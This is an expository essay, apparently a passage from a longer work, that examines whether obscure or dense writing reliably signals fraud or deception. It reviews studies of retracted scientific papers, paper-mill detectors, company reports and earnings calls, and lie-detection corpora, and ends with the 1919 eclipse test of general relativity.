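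Fraudulent papers also had about 3.5 more references on average. Markowitz explained why this might matter in *Can linguistic patterns identify data cheats?*, a post on Retraction Watch, a blog that tracks retractions. References make a paper look legitimate, but a reader also has to work out what each one claims and how it fits the argument. On this view, frauds write obscurely and cite heavily to make their papers harder to check.

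The pairs did not match on country. Seventy-nine of the fraudulent papers had a first author based in Asia, compared with 42 of the honest ones. If many of these authors were writing in a second language, this alone could raise the fraudulent papers' average score. Markowitz and Hancock found no sign that the gap between fraudulent and honest papers varied by continent. But their test would give the same result if fraud made no difference anywhere and papers from Asia scored higher.

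But the imbalance is too small to explain the whole effect. The average scores differ by 1.63 points, and the shares of papers from Asia differ by 15 percentage points. For the imbalance alone to produce the gap in scores, papers from Asia would have to score about 11 points higher than the rest, three times the spread of scores within a group. Differences within a continent could still explain some of the gap, for example between universities that pay for English-language editing and those that don't.

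### Word counts and smaller studies

Braud and Søgaard (2017), in *Is writing style predictive of scientific fraud?*, got much better results from the same 506 papers without measuring obfuscation. Their program classified 71.7% of the papers correctly using only counts of the individual words in each. Adding short phrases and fragments of sentence structure raised this to 76.0%. Measures closer to what a reader would call style did badly. Causal words alone gave 58.4%, hedges such as "presumably" gave 54.1%, and the logical relations between clauses gave about the same as hedges. Features of linguistic complexity and argument structure brought no improvement.

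Raw word counts can help identify fraudulent papers for reasons unrelated to style. Many technical terms were correlated with fraud in this sample, but Braud and Søgaard suspect that the program had learned coincidences in the data. If several fraudulent papers happened to be about the same protein, its name would look like a sign of fraud. Braud and Søgaard were more interested in the finding that fraudulent papers contained fewer comparisons, although the correlation was weak (−0.16). They found no significant link between fraud and causal words, which are one of the five parts of the index.

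The suspicion about subject matter fits the findings of a Utrecht University thesis, *Can linguistic features unmask fraudulent research?* (Schmidt, 2022). Schmidt built a program that could tell retracted papers from others, but only within the topic and journal she had trained it on. Adding measures of readability, complexity, vocabulary variety and number of references did not help.

In an undergraduate thesis, *The Psychology of Scientific Fraud*, Zubaly (2024) tried to match papers more thoroughly, by country, first author's gender and university prestige as well as subject and year. The 44 fraudulent papers scored higher on the obfuscation index than the 44 honest ones (d = 0.32), but the difference was not statistically significant. A study this small would miss a real difference of that size about two times in three, so the result should not be counted as evidence against the effect.

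Zubaly also made a new suggestion, that a fraud might write obscurely to get invented results past his own co-authors, because colleagues expose more frauds than readers do. Fraudulent papers with several authors did have the highest average score, and honest papers with one author had the lowest. But with only 22 papers in each group, these differences were not statistically significant either.

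A bigger problem for the index was that its parts mostly did not correlate as expected. If obfuscation were a single trait, papers with a lot of jargon would usually be abstract and hard to read too. In Zubaly's sample, 70% of the correlations between the parts were in the wrong direction, negligible or statistically unreliable. Even in the original 506 papers, the correlation between jargon and the Flesch score was only −0.06. So readers who judge density by jargon and readers who judge it by the length of words and sentences will often pick out different papers.

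Other signs have changed direction between studies. *Use of positive terms and certainty language in retracted and non-retracted articles* (Dehdarirad and Schirone, 2026) compared 331 biochemistry papers retracted for misconduct with 331 that had not been retracted. The retracted papers used fewer positive terms, as the index predicts. But they also used less certain language about their findings, whereas Stapel's fraudulent papers had used more certain language than his genuine ones.

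### A replication with 800 pairs

In *Retractions Revisited*, published in October 2026, Markowitz repeated the comparison with newer papers and more than three times as many. He started from 43,261 retracted papers published since 2013, of which 16,663 had a retraction notice. Two language models sorted the notices by reason for retraction, agreeing almost perfectly, and a third settled the disagreements. This gave 1,540 papers retracted for fraud. For 800 of them, Markowitz could get the full text of both the fraudulent paper and a genuine paper from the same journal and year. The topic also matched in 98% of the pairs.

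The index again came out higher for the frauds, but with a d of 0.27, down from 0.44. The table gives the difference on each part in both studies. (The figures for the 253 pairs follow from the test statistics that the earlier study published.)

| Fraudulent papers had | 253 pairs, 1973–2013 | 800 pairs, 2013–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Jargon | more (d = 0.30) | more (0.23) |
| Abstraction | more (0.34) | more (0.28) |
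| Causal words | more (0.21) | more (0.16) |
| Positive words | fewer (0.25) | fewer (0.28) |
| Flesch readability | lower (0.20) | **higher (0.35)** |
| Whole index | higher (0.44) | higher (0.27) |
| References | more (0.23) | **fewer (0.10)** |

The fraudulent papers in the newer sample were easier to read by the Flesch formula, and this was the largest difference among the parts compared. They had more unfamiliar words but shorter words or sentences, whereas the popular rule treats unfamiliar words and long sentences as the same warning. The formula doesn't measure whether the papers were easier to understand. They also had fewer references, which counts against the idea that fraudulent papers pile up references to slow the reader down.

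These differences are too small for a reader to notice. On average, 31.3% of the words in these papers were missing from the dictionary, and fraudulent papers averaged about eight more such words per thousand than honest ones (d = 0.23). The difference in readability was about 2.5 points on the Flesch scale, where the papers averaged 34.

### Missing detail

Markowitz compared three explanations for why a fraud's vocabulary might differ. Frauds might add references to make checking slower. They might distance themselves from the lie, for instance by writing "we" less often. Or they might have less to describe, because the experiment never took place. The last idea comes from psychological research on how people tell real memories from imagined ones, which found that real memories tend to contain more detail about what a person saw and where. Markowitz used the number of adjectives as a measure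 of detail.

He then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference between two groups goes along with a difference in something else. Fraudulent papers were 0.53 units lower on adjectives than genuine ones, and a paper one unit lower on adjectives tended to be 0.45 units higher on obfuscation. Multiplying these gives 0.24, most of the total difference of 0.27 in obfuscation. References and distancing accounted for almost none of that difference.

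If this explanation is right, most of the frauds weren't trying to confuse anyone, although the original study called their style "a strategic and purposeful tactic". The sign would also be less useful, because an honest author who reports too little detail would look the same.

However, part of the link between missing adjectives and obfuscation is true by definition, because jargon here means any word outside a dictionary that includes ordinary adjectives. Suppose a paper has 1,000 words, 313 of them outside the dictionary, and we delete ten common adjectives. The paper now has 313 such words out of 990, so its jargon score rises from 31.3% to 31.6% without a single new technical term. Some words also count twice. Markowitz's examples include "more" as both an adjective and a quantifier, so a paper that avoids it has fewer adjectives and also scores as more "abstract".

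Adjectives are also a crude measure of detail. "We gave 12 male rats 5 mg of the drug at 9 a.m." is detailed but has one adjective. A mediation analysis of finished texts also can't establish causation. People writing in a second language may use fewer adjectives whether or not their data are real, and Markowitz doesn't report matching the pairs by country. The missing-detail explanation is plausible, and Stapel's papers are consistent with it, but nobody has yet tested it by counting the details that a particular experiment should have produced.

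Markowitz also used software to look for signs of shared data, and estimated that the odds of a fraudulent paper providing open data were a little over a third of the odds for an honest one. He found no such difference for computer code. Honest researchers often withhold their data too, but a missing dataset is more directly relevant than wording to whether the data exist.

Counting jargon also ignores whether the author uses it correctly. AlphaGalileo's *Five early warning signs of research misconduct*, a press release about a study of retracted articles, includes wrong or inconsistent use of technical terms among its warning signs. A specialist might notice such misuse on a first reading, but a program that counts unfamiliar words would give a term the same score whether or not it was used correctly.

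### How much a flag is worth

To work out what these results mean for a single paper, we need the base rate of fraud, which nobody knows. Bik, Casadevall and Fang (2016), in *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications*, inspected the images in 20,621 papers by eye. They found problems in 3.8% of the papers, and at least half of those looked deliberate, which suggests a base rate of about 2%. Adam Day, whose company makes tools to detect fake papers, estimates in a report from the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) that up to 2% of the papers published in 2022 came from paper mills, businesses that fabricate papers and sell them to researchers. He puts the figure closer to 3% in biology and medicine.

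Each of these estimates covers only one kind of fraud, so 2% is an assumption, and possibly a low one. Using it is still much better than using the number of retractions, since most frauds probably go undetected.

Markowitz reports how well several models could separate the 800 fraudulent papers from the 800 honest ones. The accuracy figures in his text and table differ slightly because he ran the validation more than once. The text gives 60.7% for the five parts of the index and 71.6% for a model using all the LIWC word categories, while the table gives 60.6% and 72.4%. The calculation below uses the table's figures because only the table has hit rates for every model. It assumes 1,000 papers, of which 20 are fraudulent.

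| What the model uses | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Frauds flagged | Honest papers flagged | Flagged papers that are fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five parts of the index | 66.9% | 45.6% | 1.47 | 13 | 447 | 2.9% |
| 109 word categories | 76.3% | 31.5% | 2.4 | 15 | 309 | 4.7% |
| 9,087 words and two-word phrases | 77.4% | 26.1% | 3.0 | 15 | 256 | 5.7% |

The obfuscation index flags almost half of all papers, including about 33 honest ones for every fraudulent one. A flag therefore raises the probability of fraud only from 2% to 2.9%. The accuracy of 60.6% sounds more impressive because half the papers in the test were fraudulent. The larger models do better, but they use many features besides obscurity. In the model with all the word categories, the strongest signs of fraud included fewer words like "but" and "without" and a greater focus on the past.

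Estimates of how common fraud is vary greatly between fields. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* found image-related problems in 40% of papers on one type of bleeding around the brain, though these can be honest mistakes. It also cites an estimate that one paper in seven involves fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. If one paper in seven were fraudulent, a flag from the index would raise the probability that a paper is fraudulent from 14% to 19%, and a flag from the 109 categories would raise it to 28%, so most flagged papers would still be honest.

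All these hit rates come from frauds who got caught, and it is hard to know which way that biases them. If careless writing attracts attention, undetected frauds write better than the ones in the sample, and the true hit rate is lower. The true rate is higher if obscure writing stops people from checking, because the frauds who are best at it have never had a paper retracted. Undetected frauds among the supposedly honest partners matter much less, since at a base rate of 2% there would be about 16 of them in 800.

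The studies compared fraudulent papers with genuine ones from the same journal, which was the right way to isolate the effect of fraud but makes the results hard for newcomers to a field to apply. They usually don't know how obscure the field's ordinary papers are. If they find an immunology paper more obscure than a psychology paper, they may only be noticing a difference between the two fields.

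### Paper mills and simple prose

Markowitz suggests that paper mills may explain why the newer frauds had more readable prose. A mill makes money by producing many papers quickly, often by changing the gene or cancer in a template, and the resulting papers may be simple, formulaic and short of detail. A mill also has little reason to confuse readers, since a paper that looks like hundreds of others is less likely to attract questions.

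He also mentions that language models tend to write more simply than scientists do, but this seems a less likely explanation. *A Structural Shift in the Readability of Ophthalmology Abstracts in Late 2023* covers 198,201 abstracts from 67 journals. Their Flesch scores rose slowly for two decades, then fell sharply after October 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release. If language models caused that fall, they make scientific abstracts score as harder to read. Retracted papers also seem to contain more text written by language models. According to *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025), 15.8% of the retracted papers from 2024 had at least one of 12 words typical of language models in the title or abstract, compared with 8.1% of published papers. Language models should therefore have made recent frauds look less readable.

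There is better evidence that paper mills write in a formulaic way. Bless, Waldis and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Evolution of Scientific Misconduct*, found that retracted papers were more repetitive. The number of different nouns divided by the total number of nouns averaged 0.57 in retracted papers and 0.68 in others. Retracted papers also overused vague adverbs such as "vigorously", while the others had more cautious words such as "likely".

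Bless and colleagues then trained language models to recognise different kinds of misconduct from the text. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of frauds caught with the share of flags that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1. The best model scored 0.93 for paper-mill products but only 0.80 for papers with falsified or fabricated data. A plausible reason is that a scientist who changes a few numbers in a real study can leave the text unchanged, while a mill has to produce the whole paper. However, the honest papers in the study were the most cited ones in each field, so the models may partly have learned to recognise highly cited papers.

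Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, trained a model on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 retracted paper-mill papers and an equal number of papers presumed honest. On new papers from the same sources, it flagged 87% of the mill papers and 4% of the honest ones, so a mill paper was about 20 times as likely to be flagged (the likelihood ratio). If 2% of all papers came from mills, a flagged paper would have a 29% chance of being one of them. Scancar and colleagues assumed a rate of 10% for cancer research, where mills seem to be especially active, and calculated that about 70% of flagged papers would come from mills.

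A ratio of 20 is far higher than any the obfuscation index has achieved, and better than the usual standard for a useful medical test. But the model appears to detect a template, which a reader can't do after seeing only one paper made from it.

The figure may also overstate how well the model works. To avoid including undetected frauds, Scancar and colleagues chose most of their honest papers from four leading journals or from Norway, Sweden and Finland, and used Taiwanese papers to represent authors whose first language is Chinese. Only 5% of the honest papers in the main set came from mainland China, whereas Chinese institutions produced a large share of the mill papers. The model could therefore have learned, in part, to recognise how Chinese scientists write English. Scancar and colleagues found it reassuring that there were few false alarms and that most of the mill papers the model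 missed were Chinese. But the test included so few honest Chinese papers that there were few chances for the model to flag one wrongly. When they ran it on 2.6 million cancer papers, it flagged 36% of those from China and 2% of those from the United States, and nobody knows how many of the flagged papers were honest but similar in style to mill papers.

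## Company reports and everyday lies

Researchers can compare reports from companies punished for false accounts with other companies' reports, much as they compare retracted papers with other papers, because American regulators publish the names of the companies they punish. But much of the research on hard-to-read reports is about ordinary companies that had a bad year, so it is only indirect evidence about fraud.

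### Bad years and long sentences

Li (2008), in *Annual Report Readability, Current Earnings, and Earnings Persistence*, was the first to test the idea on a large scale. Li measured the Fog Index and length of the annual reports that American companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator. Li's 2006 draft covers 55,719 reports filed between 1994 and 2004. Companies with lower earnings wrote longer reports with higher Fog scores. When a company's earnings fell, its report also tended to be harder to read than the previous year's.

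Li judged this effect small in practice, which makes sense because an annual report includes the accounts, so a company can't hide a loss behind long sentences. Obscurity might be more useful to a manager whose company has made a profit that won't last, because the accounts don't show next year's results. Li found that profits lasted less well at companies with hard-to-read reports. This effect was larger than the first, and comparable to that of accruals, the gap between a company's reported earnings and the cash it took in.

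These managers may have been hiding something, but poor or temporary results may also take more explaining. A company with a loss might have to describe a closed factory, a lawsuit and new loan terms, while one with a steady profit can say that customers kept buying. Robert Bloomfield, whose theory about how hard it is to extract information helped inspire Li's study, weighed several rival explanations in a published discussion of the study (Bloomfield, 2008).

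Siano and Wysocki (2019), in *The Primacy of Numbers in Financial and Accounting Disclosures*, found a more mundane explanation for Li's link between readability and profit, which is that text with more numbers tends to use simpler words. They first showed this in *Wall Street Journal* articles that were not mainly about company earnings and whose writers had no losses of their own to hide, and it held even for single sentences. They found the same pattern in the part of company reports where managers discuss the results. Once they took the share of numbers into account, most of Li's link disappeared.

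This could happen because a manager who doesn't give a figure may use longer words. Instead of "Sales rose 12% to $340 million", the manager may write that sales "improved considerably, reflecting favourable conditions in our principal markets". Part of the link may also come from the software analysis, because most researchers delete numbers from a text first. That cuts the sentence with the figures from six words to four and makes it look even easier to read.

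The managers may still be hiding something, because leaving out the figures is a good way to hide a poor result. Siano and Wysocki say they can't tell whether numbers make the surrounding text simpler or whether the managers' aims shape both. But a missing figure is a more useful warning than a long sentence, because the reader knows what to ask for.

### Reports from companies that committed fraud

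Moffitt and Burns (2009), in *What Does That Mean?*, went through the SEC's enforcement releases and found 101 companies whose annual reports the SEC had cited. They paired each report with one from a company in the same industry, filed within a year of it. They then compared the managers' discussions of results, which are a good place to look for obfuscation because auditors mostly don't check them. The table gives some of the averages. (The values of d follow from the published averages and spreads.)

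| | Honest companies | Fraudulent companies | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 4,802 | 8,028 | 0.64 |
| Letters per word | 5.35 | 5.44 | 0.59 |
| Syllables per word | 1.73 | 1.76 | 0.46 |
| Words per sentence | 19.8 | 19.3 | −0.11 |
| Flesch score (higher is easier) | 40.7 | 38.5 | −0.26 |
| Fog Index (higher is harder) | 31.6 | 32.1 | 0.14 |

The fraudulent companies used longer words but slightly shorter sentences. Moffitt and Burns tried eight readability formulas, and none showed a statistically significant difference by the usual standard, though the difference in Flesch scores came very close. They point out that Flesch is the only one of the eight that uses the average number of syllables per word.

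The Fog scores look wrong, since they imply that a reader would need 32 years of schooling. Applying the standard formula to the same study's sentence lengths and shares of three-syllable words gives about 17.4 for the honest companies and 17.5 for the fraudulent ones. Perhaps the software counted too many words as complex. With either set of scores, the Fog Index is almost useless for telling the two groups apart.

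Word length is a better indicator. A cut-off halfway between the averages would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, which would raise a 2% chance of fraud to 3.2%. But the averages differ by less than a tenth of a letter per word, so a reader would need a computer to detect the difference.

The clearest difference was that the fraudulent discussions were two-thirds longer, which a reader could notice. But Moffitt and Burns matched the companies by industry and year, not by size. Big companies have more to discuss, and they may attract more attention from the SEC.

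Several other differences contradicted Moffitt and Burns's predictions. They had expected deceivers to avoid "we" and "our", but the fraudulent companies used such words 50% more often than the honest ones. Causal words were slightly more common in the fraudulent reports, as in fraudulent scientific papers.

Both researchers also worked on *Identification of fraudulent financial statements using linguistic credibility analysis* (Humpherys, Moffitt and colleagues, 2011), which analysed 202 disclosures. The fraudulent ones had more words, more pleasant and active language, more imagery and a less varied vocabulary. Humpherys and colleagues suggest that frauds write more to seem credible while saying less. This is plausible, although some measures of variety fall as any text gets longer, because more of its words are repeats. The imagery is more surprising, since fraudulent scientific papers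 scored as more abstract than honest ones. Humpherys and colleagues thought auditors could use such cues to choose which reports to examine more closely.

Executives write less of the annual report than readers might suppose, so Larcker and Zakolyukina (2012), in *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls*, studied what they say on earnings calls. Most large companies hold these calls every quarter. Executives present the results and then answer questions from analysts, who forecast earnings for investors. Larcker and Zakolyukina called a discussion deceptive if the company later had to correct its accounts and there was a sign of serious trouble. They tried four versions of this definition, and the strictest required an SEC investigation that ended in an enforcement release.

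Their models, which used categories of words, beat random guessing by 6–16% on calls not used to build them. They did at least as well as models based on the companies' accounts. If the best result means that a model caught 66% of deceptive calls and wrongly flagged 34% of the others, its likelihood ratio was about 1.9.

The main signs of deception on these calls had little to do with obscurity. Deceptive executives appealed more to what everybody supposedly knows and spoke less about shareholder value. Deceptive chief executives used more extremely positive words and fewer words expressing anxiety, while deceptive finance chiefs used more negations and extremely negative words. These signs differed by role even though both executives were discussing the same accounts.

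Other researchers have turned from style to subject matter. *What Are You Saying?* uses machine learning to detect misreporting from the topics an annual report covers and how much space it gives them. Nerissa Brown, a co-author, told Financial Executives International, a professional association, that the aim was to "measure the content and understand it in context".

### How much complexity the business requires

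A drug company's executives will use more long words than a shoe shop's, whether or not they are hiding anything. To detect obfuscation, a researcher needs to know how complicated an honest account would have been. *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures* (Bushee, Gow and Taylor, 2018) estimates this for earnings calls from the language of the analysts who ask the questions.

Analysts want to understand the company and have little reason to obscure anything. If they need long words and sentences to ask about a business, its managers probably need them to answer. The method has four steps:

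1. Calculate the Fog Index of the managers' prepared presentation, of their answers, and of the analysts' questions.
2. Use thousands of calls to estimate how the managers' Fog varies with the analysts' Fog and with features of the business, such as its size, debts, acquisitions and research spending.
3. Use these estimates to predict how complex the managers' language should be on a particular call. Bushee and colleagues call this the information component.
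4. Subtract the prediction from the managers' actual Fog. They call the remainder the obfuscation component.

In symbols, the estimate has the form

managers' Fog = a + b × analysts' Fog + (effects of the business) + remainder

Suppose two chief executives both answer questions with a Fog of 15. One runs a drug company that has just bought a rival, and analysts ask her long technical questions, so the method predicts a Fog of 15.5. Her remainder is −0.5, so she spoke a little more plainly than expected. The other runs a chain of shoe shops, and the method predicts 12 for him. His remainder is 3, about twice the typical spread. A listener who judged by the raw score would suspect both equally.

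Bushee and colleagues then checked how each component related to information asymmetry, the gap between what insiders and outsiders know about a company. They could not observe this gap directly, so they measured how hard it was to trade the shares without moving the price. Investors are reluctant to trade with people who may know more than they do, and when many investors hold back, even a small order can move the price.

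The gap was smaller when managers' language was complex because the business required it, and larger when it was more complex than that. According to Arnold's (2018) summary for the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, the study used 60,172 calls from 2002 to 2011. At median values, the obfuscation component was associated with a fall of up to 12% in how easily the shares traded. Even companies that were doing badly were informing their listeners as well as obfuscating.

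The "obfuscation component" is a remainder, so it includes everything the prediction missed, not only obfuscation. Some executives are long-winded by habit, and others are speaking a foreign language. *Causes and consequences of linguistic complexity in non-U.S. firm conference calls* (Brochet, Naranjo and Yu, 2012) linked complex speech on those calls to language barriers. The Fog Index also depends on where sentences end, and in a transcript of speech, someone other than the speaker has to decide that.

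The analysts' language is also an imperfect measure of how much complexity the business requires. If a manager introduces a needless buzzword and the analysts repeat it in their questions, the method counts some of the extra complexity as necessary.

### Whether listeners read the signal correctly

Bushee and Huang (2024), in *Do Analysts and Investors Efficiently Respond to Managerial Linguistic Complexity*, used the same split to test whether complexity predicts a company's future and whether analysts and investors notice. The working-paper version covers almost 30,000 calls from 2006 to 2016. It mainly compares each company with itself at other times, to account for executives who are always long-winded.

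Earnings growth the following year tended to be weaker after calls with more obfuscation and stronger after calls with more informative complexity. Both links were stronger at companies that might have been adjusting their accounts to look better, such as those whose earnings had matched or only just beaten the previous year's. Managers with a high obfuscation component also tended to give vaguer forecasts of their companies' earnings, which supports the idea that this component measures evasion at least in part.

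Analysts understood both signals, lowering their forecasts after obfuscation and raising them after informative complexity. Investors made the share price fall promptly when managers obfuscated, but it didn't rise after informative complexity until the first analysts' reports came out. The exception was when professional investors asked questions on the call themselves, in which case the price responded to informative complexity right away.

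Bushee and Huang also checked whether analysts respond to overall complexity, without splitting it into good and bad kinds. They found a borderline link for the presentations and none for the answers. So the analysts reacted mainly to whether the language was more complex than the subject needed, which a newcomer can't judge. Investors recognised bad complexity but failed to give credit for the good kind, which is the mistake you would expect from someone following the popular rule.

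The results still don't show how to detect fraud. Slow growth is legal, and a manager who expects it may be evasive without lying.

### Jargon between experts

The Fog Index treats *amortisation* and *unprecedented* alike because each has five syllables, although only *amortisation* has a precise meaning in accounting. *Information Flow and Market Efficiency* (Barth, Mansouri and Wöbbeking, 2025) measures jargon separately, by counting how many of the words in managers' answers appear in a finance glossary of more than 8,500 entries. The answers come from 137,144 earnings calls held from 2005 to 2019.

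After calls with more jargon, shares traded more and the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices was smaller. Dealers widen that gap when they fear a customer knows more than they do, so a narrower gap suggests the call left everyone better informed. Most people on these calls know finance well, so technical terms help them as they help mathematicians.

Perhaps managers simply use more jargon in quarters when their results are easy to interpret. To address this possibility, Barth and colleagues used the Plain Writing Act of 2010, an American law that promotes plain language in government agencies. Company managers also used less financial jargon on calls after it passed, and Barth and colleagues estimate that this reduction made the market less efficient. This evidence is weaker than the rest because the law came at the same time for every American company, soon after a financial crisis,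 and other changes at the time could have had the same effect.

*The long-term consequences of disclosure complexity on a firm's information environment*, a University of Alabama thesis, also found that outsiders were relatively well informed about companies with complex disclosures. Complexity may not be the cause, since companies that many people follow may have to explain more. But both results are hard to reconcile with the view that companies use jargon mainly to hide information.

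An amateur investor who doesn't know the terms will still be baffled, but can infer very little from that about the manager's honesty.

### Lies in everyday language

Psychologists who study ordinary lying usually expect liars to speak more simply than honest people. *How Entangled is Factuality and Deception in German?* (Velutharambath, Wührl and Klinger, 2024) sets out the standard argument. Inventing details and keeping them consistent takes mental effort, which leaves less for complicated sentences, so a lie should be shorter, simpler and less varied than the truth.

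A meta-analysis gives this argument some support. It pooled the results of 44 studies that had used software to look for 79 possible cues to lying. Liars' language showed signs of greater mental effort. They put more distance between themselves and the events they described, expressed more negative emotion, and used fewer words about what they had seen, heard or felt. They didn't sound more uncertain, although many people expect liars to hesitate. The results also varied with the kind of event and how involved the liar was in it. An earlier meta-analysis of similar research found reliable but small differences.

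Pooling can hide how much the studies disagree. *UNIDECOR* (Velutharambath and Klinger, 2023) put 14 collections of English texts into a common format and measured the same cues in each. The collections include reviews, opinions, court testimony and games in which players have to lie. The table shows how two measures of hard language correlated with honesty in some of the collections. A positive number means honest texts scored as harder, and a negative number means deceptive texts did.

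| Collection | Texts | Fog Index | Long words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions on five social issues | 2,500 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Amazon book reviews, 2014 collection | 236 | 0.01 | −0.21 |
| Amazon book reviews, 2018 collection | 3,104 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Court testimony | 121 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Messages in the strategy game Diplomacy | 17,289 | −0.09 | 0.01 |
| Stories from a radio comedy quiz | 753 | −0.21 | 0.00 |

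Fog scores were higher for the honest texts in 10 of the 14 collections, though in several the difference was near zero. The strongest correlation, 0.25, corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 with a halfway cut-off, but here the simpler texts are the suspicious ones.

Even this pattern may reflect the length of the texts rather than their difficulty. In 11 of the 14 collections, the correlation for Fog is within 0.01 of the correlation for word count. Fog shouldn't follow total length so closely, so the software may have treated each of many texts as one long sentence. The safer conclusion is that lies were often shorter than honest texts.

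The Amazon reviews are the best evidence against relying on any one cue. Fake reviews had more long words than genuine ones in the 2014 collection, but fewer in the 2018 collection. Both collections contain Amazon book reviews, and some reviews appear in both, but the researchers found their fakes in different ways.

Velutharambath and Klinger also trained a language model to recognise deception in one collection and tested it on the others, where it usually did worse. A model trained on one set of reviews had an F1 score of 0.66 on a set of hotel reviews, half of which were fake. A program that called every review fake would have scored 0.67.

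The German study by Velutharambath and colleagues is better controlled than most, because all its writers had the same task. Each argued for a statement the researchers gave them, such as that camels store fat in their humps or that eating watermelon seeds can cause indigestion. Afterwards they said whether they believed it. A text counted as deceptive if the writer argued against their own belief, whether or not the statement was true.

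The researchers checked 128 cues in 1,031 texts, including two readability scores. After correcting for the number of cues tested, they found none that reliably correlated with deception. Without the correction, 13 cues passed the usual threshold, compared with about six expected by chance, and all 13 correlations were below 0.1. Computer models did no better. One reached 65% accuracy by labeling practically every text deceptive in a test where 65% of the texts were deceptive.

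These writers were lying about their opinion of watermelon seeds, so they had little at stake, and few people would feel guilty about such a lie. People might give themselves away more when lying about a crime. But the study is evidence against the idea that lying always changes the language people use.

Gröndahl and Asokan (2019) reviewed the research on deceptive text in *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* and also found no evidence that deception leaves a trace in style that is independent of subject matter. Five of the studies they reviewed associated deception with frequent use of words like "I", and four with infrequent use. They suggest that this is because liars want to persuade but often lack first-hand experience. A fake hotel reviewer may write "I loved my room" to sound like a guest, or avoid mentioning himself because he has never been there. They recommend comparing the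 content of texts instead of looking for a deceptive style.

### Why the direction can reverse

Fraudulent companies use longer words, even though lies are often simpler than the truth. The most likely explanation is that the companies had time to prepare. Someone lying on the spot about where he was last night must invent an answer while watching his listener's reaction, and if the answer is too elaborate, he may contradict himself later. A company can spend weeks on its annual report, and colleagues can check each sentence against the rest of the story.

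Larcker and Zakolyukina describe two theories of lying that fit these situations. One emphasises the effort of inventing a story, and predicts that an unprepared liar will make short, general statements. The other emphasises the liar's attempts to control what he says. If he has rehearsed, his answers may be smooth and specific, and sometimes longer than an honest person's. Larcker and Zakolyukina conclude that theory alone can't settle whether liars should show more or less of many of the cues.

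A deceiver also has more to gain from obscurity in a document than in conversation. A confused listener can ask questions, which a liar usually wants to avoid, but someone reading an annual report can't. Several people write and edit such a report, and they are unlikely to be the executives who falsified the accounts. An employee who believes the false figures will write about them as he would about true ones, which may be one reason the differences are so small.

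The radio quiz in the table fits this explanation. Its panellists tell three strange stories, and a listener has to pick the only true one. The false stories had higher Fog scores and were longer. They are comedy written for broadcast, so nobody had to make them up under pressure.

Other evidence doesn't fit so well. The people who wrote false opinions on social issues weren't under interrogation either, but their texts were still shorter than the honest ones. Gröndahl and Asokan describe two experiments whose results were the opposite of what would be expected. Deceivers wrote longer and simpler messages by email, where they had time to think, and shorter and more complex ones in live conversation, although the live results were not statistically significant. On earnings calls, Bushee and Huang found that obfuscation in both prepared presentations and answers to questions predicted weak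 growth. But executives rehearse answers to likely questions, so their answers may be less spontaneous than they sound.

Preparation is therefore probably only one of several things that matter, along with the liar's motive and how much the listener already knows. But anyone who applies the same rule to documents and conversations can be seriously misled. A reader who has learned to distrust dense company reports may be less suspicious when a salesman gives a short, simple answer to an awkward question, although in conversation such answers are, if anything, slightly more typical of liars.

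## Honest work that is hard to follow, and frauds told plainly

Case histories show what is possible but not how often it happens, so they can't replace hit rates and false-alarm rates. Famous cases are especially unrepresentative, because people remember the baffling theory that turned out to be right and forget the many that came to nothing. Cases are still useful because we can look at what outsiders could judge by at the time, apart from the style.

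If dense language and deception always went together, two cells of this table would be empty.

| | Dense | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | General relativity in 1919; ordinary contracts; Mochizuki's work on the abc conjecture | The astronomers' report on the 1919 eclipse |
| Meant to deceive | Enron's footnotes; the Sokal hoax | Madoff's fund; a study of doorstep canvassing |

Mochizuki's work is in the honest row because nobody has given a good reason to think he is deceiving anyone. It would belong there even if his proof were wrong.

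### Relativity in 1919

On 6 November 1919, British scientists met in London to hear that starlight bends near the Sun by about as much as Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts. J. J. Thomson, the discoverer of the electron and president of the Royal Society, conceded that nobody had yet stated the theory in clear language. If the popular rule that hard-to-follow language is a sign of fraud were right, this should have counted heavily against Einstein.

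General relativity was hard to follow mostly because of its mathematics. It describes gravity as a curvature of four-dimensional space and time, and even Einstein needed a friend, the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, to find the right geometry. Longair (2015), in *Bending space–time*, adds that the First World War had cut British physicists off from their German colleagues. Einstein's papers reached the astronomer Arthur Eddington through a friend in neutral Holland. Eddington soon wrote an account of the theory in English, which let other physicists follow it, but only if they were willing to learn the mathematics.

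But they could check a number the theory predicts, which is how far the Sun bends starlight. Newton's physics, if it applies to light at all, implies that the Sun deflects a ray grazing its edge by 0.87 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Einstein's theory gives twice as much, 1.75. During a total eclipse, astronomers can photograph stars that appear close to the Sun and compare their positions with photographs taken when the Sun is elsewhere in the sky. Someone can understand this comparison without knowing any of the geometry.

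Two British expeditions photographed the eclipse of 29 May 1919 to measure how much the Sun bends starlight. On the island of Principe, off West Africa, clouds left Eddington with only a few usable stars, and he measured 1.61 ± 0.31 arcseconds. At Sobral in Brazil, a small back-up telescope gave 1.98 ± 0.12. The Sobral figure is almost two margins of error above Einstein's prediction, but more than nine above the Newtonian one.

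A suspicious reader could still have objected to the astronomers' decision to leave out some of the photographs. The larger telescope at Sobral produced blurred images, probably because the Sun had heated its mirror. These photographs gave a deflection of 0.93, close to the Newtonian value, if the heat had changed their scale, and 1.52 if it hadn't. The astronomers judged them too unreliable to use, and so set aside the one figure that might have favoured Newton. But they published both figures with their reasons, so anyone could argue with the decision. When staff at the Royal Greenwich Observatory remeasured the blurred plates with a modern machine in the late 1970s, they got about 1.55.

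The astronomers' report is both plain and honest. Longair compares it to a *Boy's Own Paper* adventure story. It includes the thunderstorm on the morning of the eclipse, the disappointment when the plates came out blurred, and advice to other astronomers to repeat the observation. Astronomers did so in South Australia in 1922 and measured a starlight deflection of 1.77 ± 0.3 arcseconds.

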